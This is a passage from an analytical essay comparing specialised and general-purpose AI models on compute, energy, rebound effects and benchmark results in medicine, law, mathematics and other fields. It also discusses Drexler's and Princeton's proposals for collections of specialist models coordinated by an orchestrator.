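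The study's models are also old. The best text generator among them dates from 2024, before reasoning models and agents came into wide use. Both have probably increased the share of AI's energy used for text generation, where a small model cannot always replace a large one.

### The rebound effect

All of these estimates assume that people would ask for the same amount of AI work as before. The rebound effect is the growth in use that follows when something becomes cheaper. Its size depends on *ε*, the price elasticity of demand. If each request becomes cheaper by a factor of *k*, the number of requests grows by a factor of about *k*^*ε*. If the compute per request has also fallen by a factor of *k*, total compute changes by a factor of

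*k*^*ε* ÷ *k* = *k*^(*ε* − 1)

Suppose specialised systems cut both the compute and the price of each request to a tenth. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, use roughly triples and total compute falls by 68%. With an elasticity of 1, use grows tenfold and total compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.2, use grows almost 16-fold and total compute rises by 58%.

There seems to be no causal estimate of this elasticity for AI, but total use has grown rapidly as prices have fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its publications, compute spending has grown 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

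Only part of this growth can be a rebound. Models also became able to do more, and much of the spending went on research and training. Investors paid for some of that spending in advance. In 2025, Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. A better test would compare use of the same model before and after a price change. OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna comes close to such a test, because OpenAI cut the price of another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, by only 20% on the same day. If OpenAI released usage figures for both, researchers could see how much more Luna's use grew than Terra's.

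Tasks also appear to use more computation than before, which can cancel out a fall in the unit price even if the number of tasks stays the same. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose while the price of a given level of performance fell, because people turned to larger models and more reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes rising inference costs per task to models completing longer tasks. Thoughtworks reports Gartner's prediction that the inference cost of an agent's workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028, partly because agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. Much of this increase comes from changes in what people ask AI to do, so it is not purely a response to price, though lower prices make these uses affordable.

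The rebound within a narrow task may be small. A firm that receives a million reviews a month cannot classify two million, however little compute the classifier uses, although it might begin to classify emails it used to ignore. The indirect effect is probably larger, because the firm or its cloud provider can put the freed chips to other work, including training frontier models. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips says demand continues to exceed supply. While this is true, total compute depends mainly on how many chips manufacturers can produce, and specialised systems mostly change what those chips are used for.

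That supply is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total use grew at the same rate, the growth would offset a one-off saving of 17% in about two and a half months.

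## Do specialists keep their lead as general-purpose models improve?

A specialist is worth using only while it does its job about as well as the general-purpose model it replaces. The specialist stops improving when its training ends, while developers release better general-purpose models every few months. These models have already overtaken specialists in several fields, though specialists still seem well ahead in others, including chess and weather forecasting.

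### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the best-known argument for general methods, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He writes that researchers in several fields built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but then progress levelled off and a rival approach that used far more computation overtook them.

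Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A method designed around today's computers gains little from the extra capacity available a few years later. He names two methods that keep improving with more computation: search, in which a program tries many possible sequences of steps, and learning.

His examples include chess and Go. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In Go, programs succeeded about 20 years later using search and learning from self-play.

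Both winners were specialists, and the 1997 program could only play chess. In Sutton's sentence, "general" describes the method, so the essay isn't strictly about whether one model should do many tasks. It predicts that a chess program based on search will beat one based on grandmasters' rules of thumb, but it gives no reason to expect a chatbot to beat either. It also isn't an argument against fine-tuned classifiers, because they too are products of learning.

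The essay indirectly supports general-purpose models. If the systems that can use the most computation succeed, general-purpose models have an advantage because they now get the largest training budgets. But the argument works only if computation spent on a broad mix of tasks also helps with the narrow one.

### Transfer between tasks

When training on one task improves performance on another, researchers call it transfer. It can happen in a neural network because the tasks share parameters. If training on programming adjusts the parameters in a way that helps the model keep track of many conditions, the same adjustment may help it read a contract.

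A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a specialist's lead depends on transfer, the benefit that training in one field brings to another. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 10,000 units of compute, 10 of which go to legal training. If each of the other units is worth 1% as much as a unit of legal training, the model has the equivalent of about 110 units of legal training. That puts it ahead of a legal specialist trained from scratch with 50 units, but behind a specialist that starts from the general-purpose model and adds 20 units, for a total of 130. If the next general-purpose model uses twice as much compute with the same mix of training, it has the equivalent of 220 units and overtakes both specialists.

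Training a model on some tasks can also improve its performance on others. Reflection AI's coding model Beam got better at web browsing during a phase of training that included no browsing tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026). This is the company's own account, and coding and browsing probably overlap, since both involve planning steps and calling tools.

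Training a model for one kind of task can also make it worse at others. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that when the information company Thomson Reuters tried simple fine-tuning for legal work, its models got better at the target tasks but worse at others. Developers often mix general text into the specialised training data to limit this damage.

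Andrew Ng argues in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* that transfer is weaker than many people assume. He writes that researchers often have to find or generate a lot of field-specific data to make a frontier model good at a particular programming language or a niche in healthcare. They may also build many simulated environments for it to practise in when teaching it to use a web browser. If Ng is right, some of what looks like transfer is specialist training inside a general-purpose model, and a specialist's lead may end when a large developer decides to train for its field.

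### Olympiad mathematics

The clearest example of general-purpose models catching up is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the July 2024 contest problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning algorithm earlier used to master chess and Go. It wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step, and trained on each proof that passed. It trained on millions of problems in the weeks before the contest and continued to train on variations of the contest questions during it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds.

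People had to translate the problems into formal language before the two systems could attempt them. Some solutions took up to three days, compared with the nine hours that contestants get, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

A year later, a version of Google's Gemini scored 35. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it read the official questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. But Google had given this version extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems, so it was a general-purpose model with some specialist preparation.

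Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced the same score. Willison quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company's model was not specific to the olympiad. According to The Independent, the organisers recognised only Google's result because OpenAI had not officially entered.

By 2026, a cheap open-weight model could reach a similar level. Cline, which makes a coding agent, gave eight general-purpose models that year's problems and told them only to submit their best complete solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, at roughly 1/140 of the cost of Claude Fable 5. The test was unofficial, and the margin was small enough that a different judge might have put the model below gold.

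The problems change every year, so these scores don't measure progress exactly, but the specialised systems held their lead for only about a year. They still offer certainty, because software can confirm that a Lean proof is correct, whereas human graders had to read Gemini's proofs.

### Finance and medicine

In 2023, Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model, BloombergGPT, from scratch, like the 50-unit legal specialist in the toy calculation. About half of its training text was financial. Training on roughly 570 billion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6*N* rule. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Xianzhi Li and colleagues, compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of GPT-4. On ConvFinQA, a set of linked questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right without seeing any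 examples, and BloombergGPT got 43%.

Most specialised medical models start from a general-purpose model. Comparing a specialist with that general-purpose model shows whether the medical training helped, while comparing it with the best general-purpose model available shows whether a hospital that wants the most accurate answers should use it.

Medical training often helps, but not always. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, finds gains over the base models on most of its datasets. *MedMeta* (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of medical reviews and used language models to judge the answers. Google's medical model MedGemma scored higher than the general-purpose Gemma when both relied on memory, but their scores did not differ significantly when both received the source papers. This suggests that the medical training mainly improved recall, which a search system can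 replace.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, understood medical jargon less well than the general-purpose version and was more overconfident about it. The fine-tuning seemed to put too much weight on parts of the network that respond to jargon, without reorganising the model's knowledge.

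The best general-purpose models usually beat the specialists. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), which tested 38 models on medical cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of the best specialist, one of the Baichuan series. *PsychePass* (2026) found the same in counselling, though the specialists remained competitive on empathy. Specialised medical models win some comparisons. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) found that MedGPT scored well on both safety and effectiveness, while every general-purpose model it tested scored lower on safety than on effectiveness. The general-purpose models in that test are now more than a year old.

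Results in other fields are similar. On *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which asks questions about experimental evidence shown in images, four science specialists averaged 25.0% and 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%. The two groups differ in size and age, so this doesn't show that scientific training is useless. *ELBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence of how a specialist's lead changes over time. Two education models, each built on a large general-purpose model, lost their lead within months as ordinary updates brought general-purpose models up to or past their scores.

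In Medmarks, a general-purpose model caught up with a medical model on questions with checkable answers while using less compute per token. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, won 55.2% of its comparisons on these questions, compared with 50.0% for the older Qwen model it was built from. The newer general-purpose Qwen3 30B-A3B won 55.9%, and it uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, roughly a tenth as many as Baichuan-M2. On open-ended questions, the medical model was still ahead, at 47.6% to 41.3%.

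### Chess, proteins, weather and tables

Chess engines have one of the largest leads. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a rating of around 3,600 on computer rating lists. At a tournament for general-purpose models in August 2025, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen guessed that the winner, OpenAI's o3, played at about 1,200. In the Elo system, the weaker player's expected score per game is

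1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

where *d* is the difference in rating. A difference of 2,400 gives about one point in a million games. The ratings come from different groups of players and o3 is an old model, so this is only a rough indication of how far behind general-purpose models were.

This weakness probably comes more from what developers train for than from any limit of the networks. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on 10 million games that Stockfish had evaluated. Without searching ahead, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people. A developer could include similar data in the training of a frontier model, but few customers would pay for the added chess skill when Stockfish is free.

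A specialist's lead is safer in protein structure prediction. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks, together with related sequences from other organisms, and predicts where each atom lies. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. Jumper, Evans and colleagues report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a frontier model. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that laboratories had measured over decades, and ordinary text describes hardly any of them in enough detail to replace the measurements.

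The size of the input makes weather forecasting difficult for a language model. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a specialised model that uses 227 values at each of about a million points on the globe, or some 235 million numbers for one moment in time. If a language model with 50 billion active parameters could read each number as a single token, reading them all once would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as classifying 1.6 million film reviews. GraphCast has 37 million parameters and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one AI chip. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Training it took about four weeks on 32 chips.

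Tables of numbers, such as a bank's records of past loans, also suit specialists. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a model trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, in 2.8 seconds it beat a combination of older methods that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN works on tables from any field, so it specialises in a format more than a subject.

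None of these results compares a specialist with a 2026 frontier model, so the case that specialists will keep their lead in proteins, weather and tables depends mostly on the nature of the data. Frontier models are more likely to run specialist programs as tools than to replace them.

Datadog, a company that monitors computer systems, is a commercial example of the same kind. It trained a model on its own huge store of measurements to forecast time series, such as the load on a server. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* reports that the model did better when Datadog left out all public time-series data, so broader training data made this specialist worse.

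### Training on one firm's own data

*Small but mighty* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises a July 2026 Financial Times article on whether specialised models keep their advantage. The next generation of larger models has often quickly overtaken models tuned for medicine, law or finance. If general-purpose models soon absorb professional knowledge in this way, a firm might gain a more durable advantage by tuning a model on information that only it has.

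The main example is a model from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes how the fund's researchers trained it for six tasks, such as deciding whether an article matters to a senior investor. Investors find these decisions easy but struggle to explain them. For instance, an article about Donald Trump's threat of tariffs on China was relevant, but one about his claim to Greenland was not.

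Frontier models got about half the answers right with a simple instruction and around 75% with instructions that experts had written. Bridgewater then fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-235B on labelled examples. Outside contractors wrote the first labels, many of which were wrong. To find the mistakes without having the fund's experts check every label, the researchers trained a model on these labels and used it to relabel the same documents. The experts then reviewed only the cases where the model and the contractors disagreed.

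The final model was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the best frontier model, which Hedge Fund Alpha identifies as GPT 5.5. Its error rate was therefore about 30% lower (15.3% compared with 21.8%), and it cost 13.8 times less to run per task. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3 scored 44.8%.

This result calls for caution. The Decoder points out that the evaluation was internal and that both companies have an interest in its success. Thinking Machines sells the software that Bridgewater used for training. The test also compares a model trained on the fund's own judgements with models that worked from written instructions. A frontier model fine-tuned on the same labels might do as well, though it would probably cost more to run.

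The evidence that the advantage will last is even weaker. Bridgewater's researchers note that GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only marginally more accurate on these tasks. This compares just two neighbouring versions, and models newer than GPT 5.5 have since come out. Still, progress in general-purpose models plausibly helps little when the right answer depends on one fund's taste.

A general-purpose model can also look up a firm's documents without any change to its parameters, but this seems to work better for facts than for an unfamiliar way of working. The software company C3 AI has a programming system that doesn't appear in public data. Lorica reports that frontier models passed 11% of the company's internal coding tests when they could only look up the documentation, and around 60% with agents and tools, though each response then took about two minutes. In MedMeta, by contrast,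 access to the source papers removed most of the specialist's advantage.

Private data may not stay private, either. The Decoder warns that a firm that gives its data to a frontier developer may end up competing with a product built on it. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar warning from executives including Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Separately, CMS says employees may not want to help train a model that could replace them.

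### What the legal results add

Law is a useful test of the claim that the lead gained by training a model for a whole profession doesn't last. The legal software company Harvey made its model Tenet by fine-tuning the open model Kimi K3 on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. According to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*, the company used no customer data, so Tenet was trained for the profession rather than for a particular firm. Tenet completed almost twice as many of the held-out tasks in Harvey's own benchmark as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points that put it second overall.

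The doubling could come from a small improvement on each criterion. A task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion, and an average task has about 50. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes a task with probability *p*⁵⁰. Raising *p* from 95.5% to 96.7% would therefore lift the completion rate from 10% to about 19%. The gain could still be valuable to a law firm, since a memo with one serious omission may need a full review.

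Tenet also did better than Kimi K3 on two outside tests of legal work that it hadn't trained on, which is evidence that its training carries over to other legal tasks. Part of the improvement on one test came from the surrounding software. Harvey's own set-up raised Kimi K3's score on that test from the published 58.8% to 67.5% without any fine-tuning.

As of 30 October 2026, the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon led a revised version of Harvey's benchmark with 27.1%, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 12.9%, and Tenet wasn't listed. Adding Harvey's 9-point gain to Kimi K3's score would put Tenet at about 22%, in fifth place, while nearly doubling Kimi K3's score would put Tenet close to second. The two versions of the benchmark aren't comparable, so this is a guess, but it suggests that Tenet would be competitive without leading.

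Frontier general-purpose models also vary in performance and cost, so a specialist can beat one and lose to another. In the same test, GPT-6 Astra completed 7.1% of the tasks at $25.46 each, while an open version of Mistral Large 4 completed 15.8% at $0.73 each.

Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (23 November 2026) reports results for a method that automatically adapts an open model to a customer's problem. The table gives each model's best score and the cost per task at that score.

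| Test | Noeri's specialised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law (PRBench) | 66.0%, $0.13 | 55.4%, $0.52 | 40.2%, $0.06 |
| Business operations (EnterpriseOps-Gym) | 50.4%, $0.02 | 35.8%, $0.39 | 22.0%, $0.04 |
| Legal work (Harvey's benchmark, version 1.0) | 40.5%, $0.92 | 18.5%, $6.40 | 7.7%, $1.29 |

If these figures are right, a model trained for a profession can still beat at least some leading models by a wide margin. But Noeri sells the method and ran the tests. The method improves both the model and the software around it, so a general-purpose model with equally good software might close part of the gap. Opus 5.5 is also a weak baseline for legal work. On Vals AI's version of the benchmark, Gemini 4 Argon completed about three times as many tasks as Opus 5.5.

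### Leading on quality and leading on cost

A specialist that has lost its lead on quality may still need less compute to run. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9% on LiveMedBench, about the same as the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%. Neither model is good enough to rely on, but the result suggests that medical training can partly make up for smaller size.

*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) makes a similar case for German medicine. After further training on German medical text, a 7-billion-parameter model won about 3.5 times as often as before against a 24-billion-parameter general-purpose model. The smaller model needs less than a third of the larger one's compute per token, but it also became wordier, which offsets some of the reduction in compute, and it sometimes mixed languages.

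Harvey reports that a specialised model was about as good as the leading frontier models at finding past cases, at a tenth of the cost per query. Harvey and the company Engram trained the 27-billion-parameter model on a set of artificial law-firm files. Because the model had learned what the files contained, it searched them more selectively and used 58% fewer tokens.

A specialised model's cost advantage is likely to last longer on tasks where quality can hardly improve. Once specialised and general-purpose models both sort nearly every news article correctly, a better frontier model adds little, and the choice depends on price. Hard legal and medical work still leaves a lot of room for improvement, so customers may switch back from a cheaper specialised model each time a better general-purpose one is released.

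The next table sets out which fields have the features that seem to protect a specialist. Some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Task | Fixed input format | Simulator or exact score | Key data absent from text | High volume | Leader on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specialist |
| Protein structure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Specialist |
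| Chess | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Specialist |
| Bridgewater's document sorting | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Specialist |
| Olympiad mathematics | No | Yes | No | No | General-purpose |
| Medical questions | No | Partly | Mostly no | Yes | General-purpose, usually |

Data that isn't in any text seems to help specialists keep their lead the most, because a large training budget can't replace measurements or judgements that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't have. Being able to score answers exactly isn't enough. Anyone can use Lean to check proofs, for example, so the developer of a general-purpose model can train with it too. A fixed input format helps mainly because it lets a small network do the task. A high volume of use matters more for cost than for quality.

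### How often a specialist needs rebuilding

Most of the language specialists described here start from an open model, which is already somewhat behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the number of days between a closed model achieving a score and an open model reaching it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

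Suppose fine-tuning adds *g* points to an open model's score on some task, frontier models improve on that task by *r* points a month, and the open model is *L* months behind. If the specialist is ready at once, it leads by *g* − *rL* points, and the lead lasts

*g* ÷ *r* − *L* months

With a gain of 8 points, monthly progress of 1 point and a delay of 3 months, the specialist leads for 5 months. If frontier models improve by a quarter of a point a month, it leads for 29 months. The argument for training on a firm's own data is that monthly progress (*r*) is small, because general progress gives models little of the firm's private knowledge.

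Where *r* is large, the firm can repeat the fine-tuning each time a better open model appears. C3 AI has been through five generations this way, according to Lorica. Repeating the training takes little compute compared with making the base model. Harvey used about 150 Nvidia chips for two months, or roughly 216,000 chip-hours. Reflection AI used about 10,500 chips of the same generation for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam. That is about 7 million chip-hours, 33 times as many as Harvey used, excluding Beam's pre-training.

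People and data cost much more than compute. Thomson Reuters' final training run used less than $450,000 of compute, but the company's technology chief, Joel Hron, told Lorica that the whole two-year effort cost roughly $40 million. The company should be able to reuse some of that work, such as the data collection and tests, for the next version. The model handles 5–10% of the inference in the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large sets of contracts. Commercial general-purpose models and smaller models handle the rest.

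Forrester, a research firm, says most businesses are still releasing such models in "a relative trickle", and expects better tools to speed this up. Each new version will depend on someone else continuing to train large general-purpose models and publish their weights.

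## Could a collection of specialists do what AGI is meant to do?

Specialists lead in some fields and general-purpose models in others, so a developer could try to cover most cognitive work by combining many specialists. This would need an orchestrator, a component that splits a job into sub-tasks, assigns them and combines the results. People disagree mainly about how capable the orchestrator has to be, and what happens when a job doesn't fit any specialist.

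### General capability as a set of services

Writers on advanced AI have often pictured AGI as a single agent that pursues goals in the world and improves itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed an alternative called comprehensive AI services. Each service performs a type of task on request, such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. In this model, general capability is a growing set of services, including services that develop new ones.

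Drexler describes tasks as points in a space, where similar tasks lie close together and each service covers an area. Suppose someone wants a Danish contract translated. Software turns the request into an embedding and picks the services with the closest embeddings, perhaps a Danish translator and a program that checks legal terms. If the contract is in Faroese and no service covers that language, the request goes to a system that trains new services. The first Faroese contract takes a lot of time and compute because it requires new data and training, but later ones take little. If the training system fails, a broader research system looks for a different network design or training method.

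Without these systems for filling gaps, the collection would have only a long list of fixed abilities. In 2019, Drexler expected that people would have to supply the fundamental innovations for some time, while AI sped up the testing.

In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he explained that "comprehensive" in the name means what "general" means in AGI, but without implying an agent. In his report, he says that anyone who thinks an AGI agent could offer services beyond the comprehensive set has either misunderstood the model or rejects it, for example as infeasible. This follows from the meaning of "comprehensive", so it isn't evidence that anyone can build the full set.

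A service can be a large model. Drexler's translation service could draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, and a frontier model used only for translation would count as a service. His proposal is therefore mainly about how to organise AI, and it doesn't imply that the services would need little compute.

In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. That difference is a bigger problem for his model than he suggests. In 2019 he struggled to see what anyone would gain by compressing general capability into a single agent. Language models aren't necessarily agents, but they showed that putting many abilities into one network can be the easiest way to get them.

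### Generality as a specialised role

In his 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler accepts that training on everything at once has been unexpectedly powerful, but argues that specialisation will win anyway, partly because of how training compute grows with model size. Developers usually increase parameters and training tokens together, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. The compute used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion. The 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters in total as the single large one.

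However, each of those small models would be trained on only a hundredth as much text as the large one. If each were trained on the same amount, the compute budget would cover only 100 of them. The small models would also have to learn grammar, arithmetic and common knowledge separately, so 100 times the parameters wouldn't hold 100 times as much distinct knowledge. Fine-tuning copies of a shared base model avoids much of this repetition, but it still requires somebody to train a good general-purpose base.

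Drexler gives two reasons why specialisation had achieved little by 2025. The people who know a field well enough to choose data and judge results mostly work in hospitals, universities and engineering departments, not in AI companies. Coordinating many models also took special engineering skill. He expects AI assistants to reduce both problems.

In this later picture, large models still coordinate the work. They interpret the request, keep track of the context and do the high-level reasoning, while smaller models provide specialist depth and handle high-volume work. Drexler's example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Biomni supports the claim that one model can coordinate a wide range of specialist resources, but it doesn't show that a collection of specialists can do without a general-purpose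 model, because it relies on one.

The commercial argument for a collection of specialists is that calling an existing program would often be cheaper, even if a general-purpose model could eventually imitate every specialist. This argument is convincing for known tasks that already have good programs. It is weaker where skills transfer between fields, or where a fixed division of labour rules out a method that a single model might have found.

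### Domain-specific superintelligence

Belova and colleagues, at Princeton, propose replacing even the large orchestrator with "societies" of small language models, each better than human experts in one field, a level they call domain-specific superintelligence. They believe that large models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where people have already written down the concepts and rules precisely, and that other fields would need similar descriptions before a model could learn to reason well in them.

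Their main structure is the knowledge graph, which stores facts as pairs of things joined by a relation. One entry might record that drug A targets protein B, and another that protein B is overactive in disease C. A program can follow the two links and generate a training question whose answer is that drug A may treat disease C. It can produce thousands of such questions, with the steps that lead to each answer. During later training, it can reward a model for following the right links as well as for reaching the right conclusion.

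The results for single specialists are promising. The group fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 medical questions of this kind, and it beat larger general-purpose models on 3,675 questions from 15 areas of medicine. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on chains of one to three links could also answer questions that needed four or five. On the hardest questions it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

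These are the group's own results, and its members have filed patent applications on the methods. The test questions are also graded by the number of links, so they probably resemble the training questions more than a doctor's ordinary work does. Both tests covered only one model in one field. Belova and colleagues do not report building or testing a society of such models.

A new field would also need a fair amount of preparation. Somebody has to collect reliable texts and write a small starting graph, then train a program to extend it, check the result and generate the questions. The group's program for extending graphs can't add new types of relation after training, and it still relies on a large language model to assemble its output. Belova and colleagues leave these problems to future research.

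The paper isn't consistent about the orchestrator. In one place it is a lightweight general-purpose model, in another a small model trained on the whole of a field such as medicine, and in a third a "general" agent that probably runs in the cloud. A model that covers medicine can handle one of the paper's examples, sending a question about diabetes to the right specialist. Another example, a supply-chain problem that involves storms, shipping records and contract law, needs a much broader orchestrator.

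### What the energy figures show

Belova and colleagues contrast two queries. A laptop running an 8-billion-parameter model answers a 64-token prompt in about 0.4 seconds at 7 watts, using about 3 joules (less than 0.001 watt-hours). A DeepSeek R1 query with 10,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens uses an estimated 29 watt-hours on DeepSeek's own servers. That is about 35,000 times as much energy, but Belova and colleagues say the workloads are too different for a like-for-like ratio.

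A rough calculation gives the laptop's energy use for a similar workload, with 10,000 tokens read and 1,500 written. If the laptop spends the whole 0.4 seconds reading the prompt, it reads 160 tokens per second and needs about 62 seconds for 10,000. Writing speed depends mainly on how fast the laptop reads from memory. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 4 gigabytes, so a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second could write about 25 tokens per second, or 1,500 in a minute. Reading and writing together take about two minutes, which at 7 watts uses about 0.24 watt-hours. The table's other figures are estimates that the Princeton paper cites for the same long query.

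| System | Energy for the long query | Relative to the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model on a laptop (calculated) | 0.24 Wh | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3 Wh | about 13 |
| DeepSeek R1 on Microsoft's Azure | 7 Wh | about 30 |
| DeepSeek R1 on DeepSeek's servers | 29 Wh | about 120 |

The laptop figure is probably too low, since long texts take extra work per token and the 7-watt figure may not include all the power the machine uses. Even so, the gap shrinks from a factor of tens of thousands to a factor of between 13 and 120. The choice of servers alone changes R1's figure fourfold.

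A society of specialists would use several models for one query. If an orchestrator and five specialists each handled the full load, together they would use about 1.4 watt-hours, roughly half as much as GPT-4o. They could use less if each read only its own part of the material, or more if they queried each other at length. These figures don't measure answer quality, and nothing suggests the laptop's model could answer the long query as well as R1.

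The 3-joule figure, which the paper takes from a commercial guide to offline assistants, therefore shows only that a short query to a small model needs little energy. It is a projection that a society of specialised models could answer hard questions from several fields with orders of magnitude less energy than a frontier model.

### Assessing a new drug

Belova and colleagues use the evaluation of a new diabetes drug to illustrate how an orchestrator would divide a job. The orchestrator could use a structure-prediction program to predict how the molecule binds to its target, and a statistics program to estimate how much the drug lowered blood sugar in a trial. Other specialists could check for interactions with common medicines and search for conflicting patents. These sub-tasks have clear inputs and outputs, and none depends much on the others. The specialists would probably do them well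 and with less compute than a frontier model.

Safety is harder to divide up. The average level of a drug in the blood is

dose per hour ÷ clearance

where clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. In this invented case, patients take 5 milligrams an hour and healthy people clear 5 litres an hour, so the level is 1 milligram per litre. The toxicology model finds the drug safe below 1.5. But the kidneys do most of the clearing, and in patients with weak kidneys the clearance falls to 2.5 litres. Their level rises to 2 milligrams per litre, which damages the kidneys and slows clearance further.

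Of the 1,000 patients who took the drug in the trial, 40 dropped out. Thirty of those had kidney damage, but the records list them only as "withdrew". Of the 960 who finished, 2 had kidney damage. The statistics program receives only the data on those who finished, so it reports a rate of 0.2% when the true rate is 3.2%.

Every specialist has answered its own question correctly, but the overall assessment is still wrong. To find the mistake, the orchestrator has to identify a possible connection between the missing patients, the kidneys and the safe dose. It can't rely on sending every result to every specialist for objections, because the number of pairs rises from 10 with five specialists to 190 with 20, and some problems involve three or more fields at once.

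Belova and colleagues anticipate part of this difficulty. In their design, specialist models can query one another. In one example, a pharmacology model receives an assessment of the kidneys before it checks whether a drug is safe. A final stage compares the answer with medical rules and can refer doubtful cases to a person. This design would probably catch the kidney problem, because doctors already know that weak kidneys can raise drug levels. It would be much less reliable for an interaction that nobody has recorded, which a knowledge graph with fixed types of relation might not even be able to represent.

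A single general-purpose model could also miss the problem, but it can read all the evidence together, so nobody has to decide in advance which parts might be connected. The advantage of a collection, which Drexler emphasises, is that separately built systems can check each other's work and are less likely to share a blind spot.

Long jobs also lose information each time one model passes a summary to another. If each handover has a 98% chance of keeping everything important, a job with 20 handovers has only a 67% chance of keeping it all to the end. A checker that catches and repairs nine out of ten losses raises this to 96%. But the checker has to recognise what is missing, which is easy when a required field on a form is blank and hard when nobody knew the information mattered.

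Drexler and the Princeton group both point out that people handle complex work through specialisation. No single person masters medicine, law and engineering, yet organisations develop drugs by combining specialists. This is good evidence that difficult work can be divided up. But human specialists also have general intelligence. A toxicologist can understand a statistician's worry about missing patients and think of an explanation, whereas a program that predicts protein structures cannot. The comparison is therefore better evidence for a team of differently trained general-purpose models than for a set of narrow programs.

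### The cost of a capable orchestrator

If the orchestrator has to detect connections of this kind, it may need to be a large model, which reduces the compute saved. Suppose a job takes 100,000 tokens. A general-purpose model with 50 billion active parameters would need 10¹⁶ FLOP to do it all. In the alternatives below, specialists with 8 billion parameters do the work and an orchestrator writes 5,000 tokens of instructions and conclusions.

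| Orchestrator | What it reads | Total FLOP | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 20,000 tokens of summaries | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 80% |
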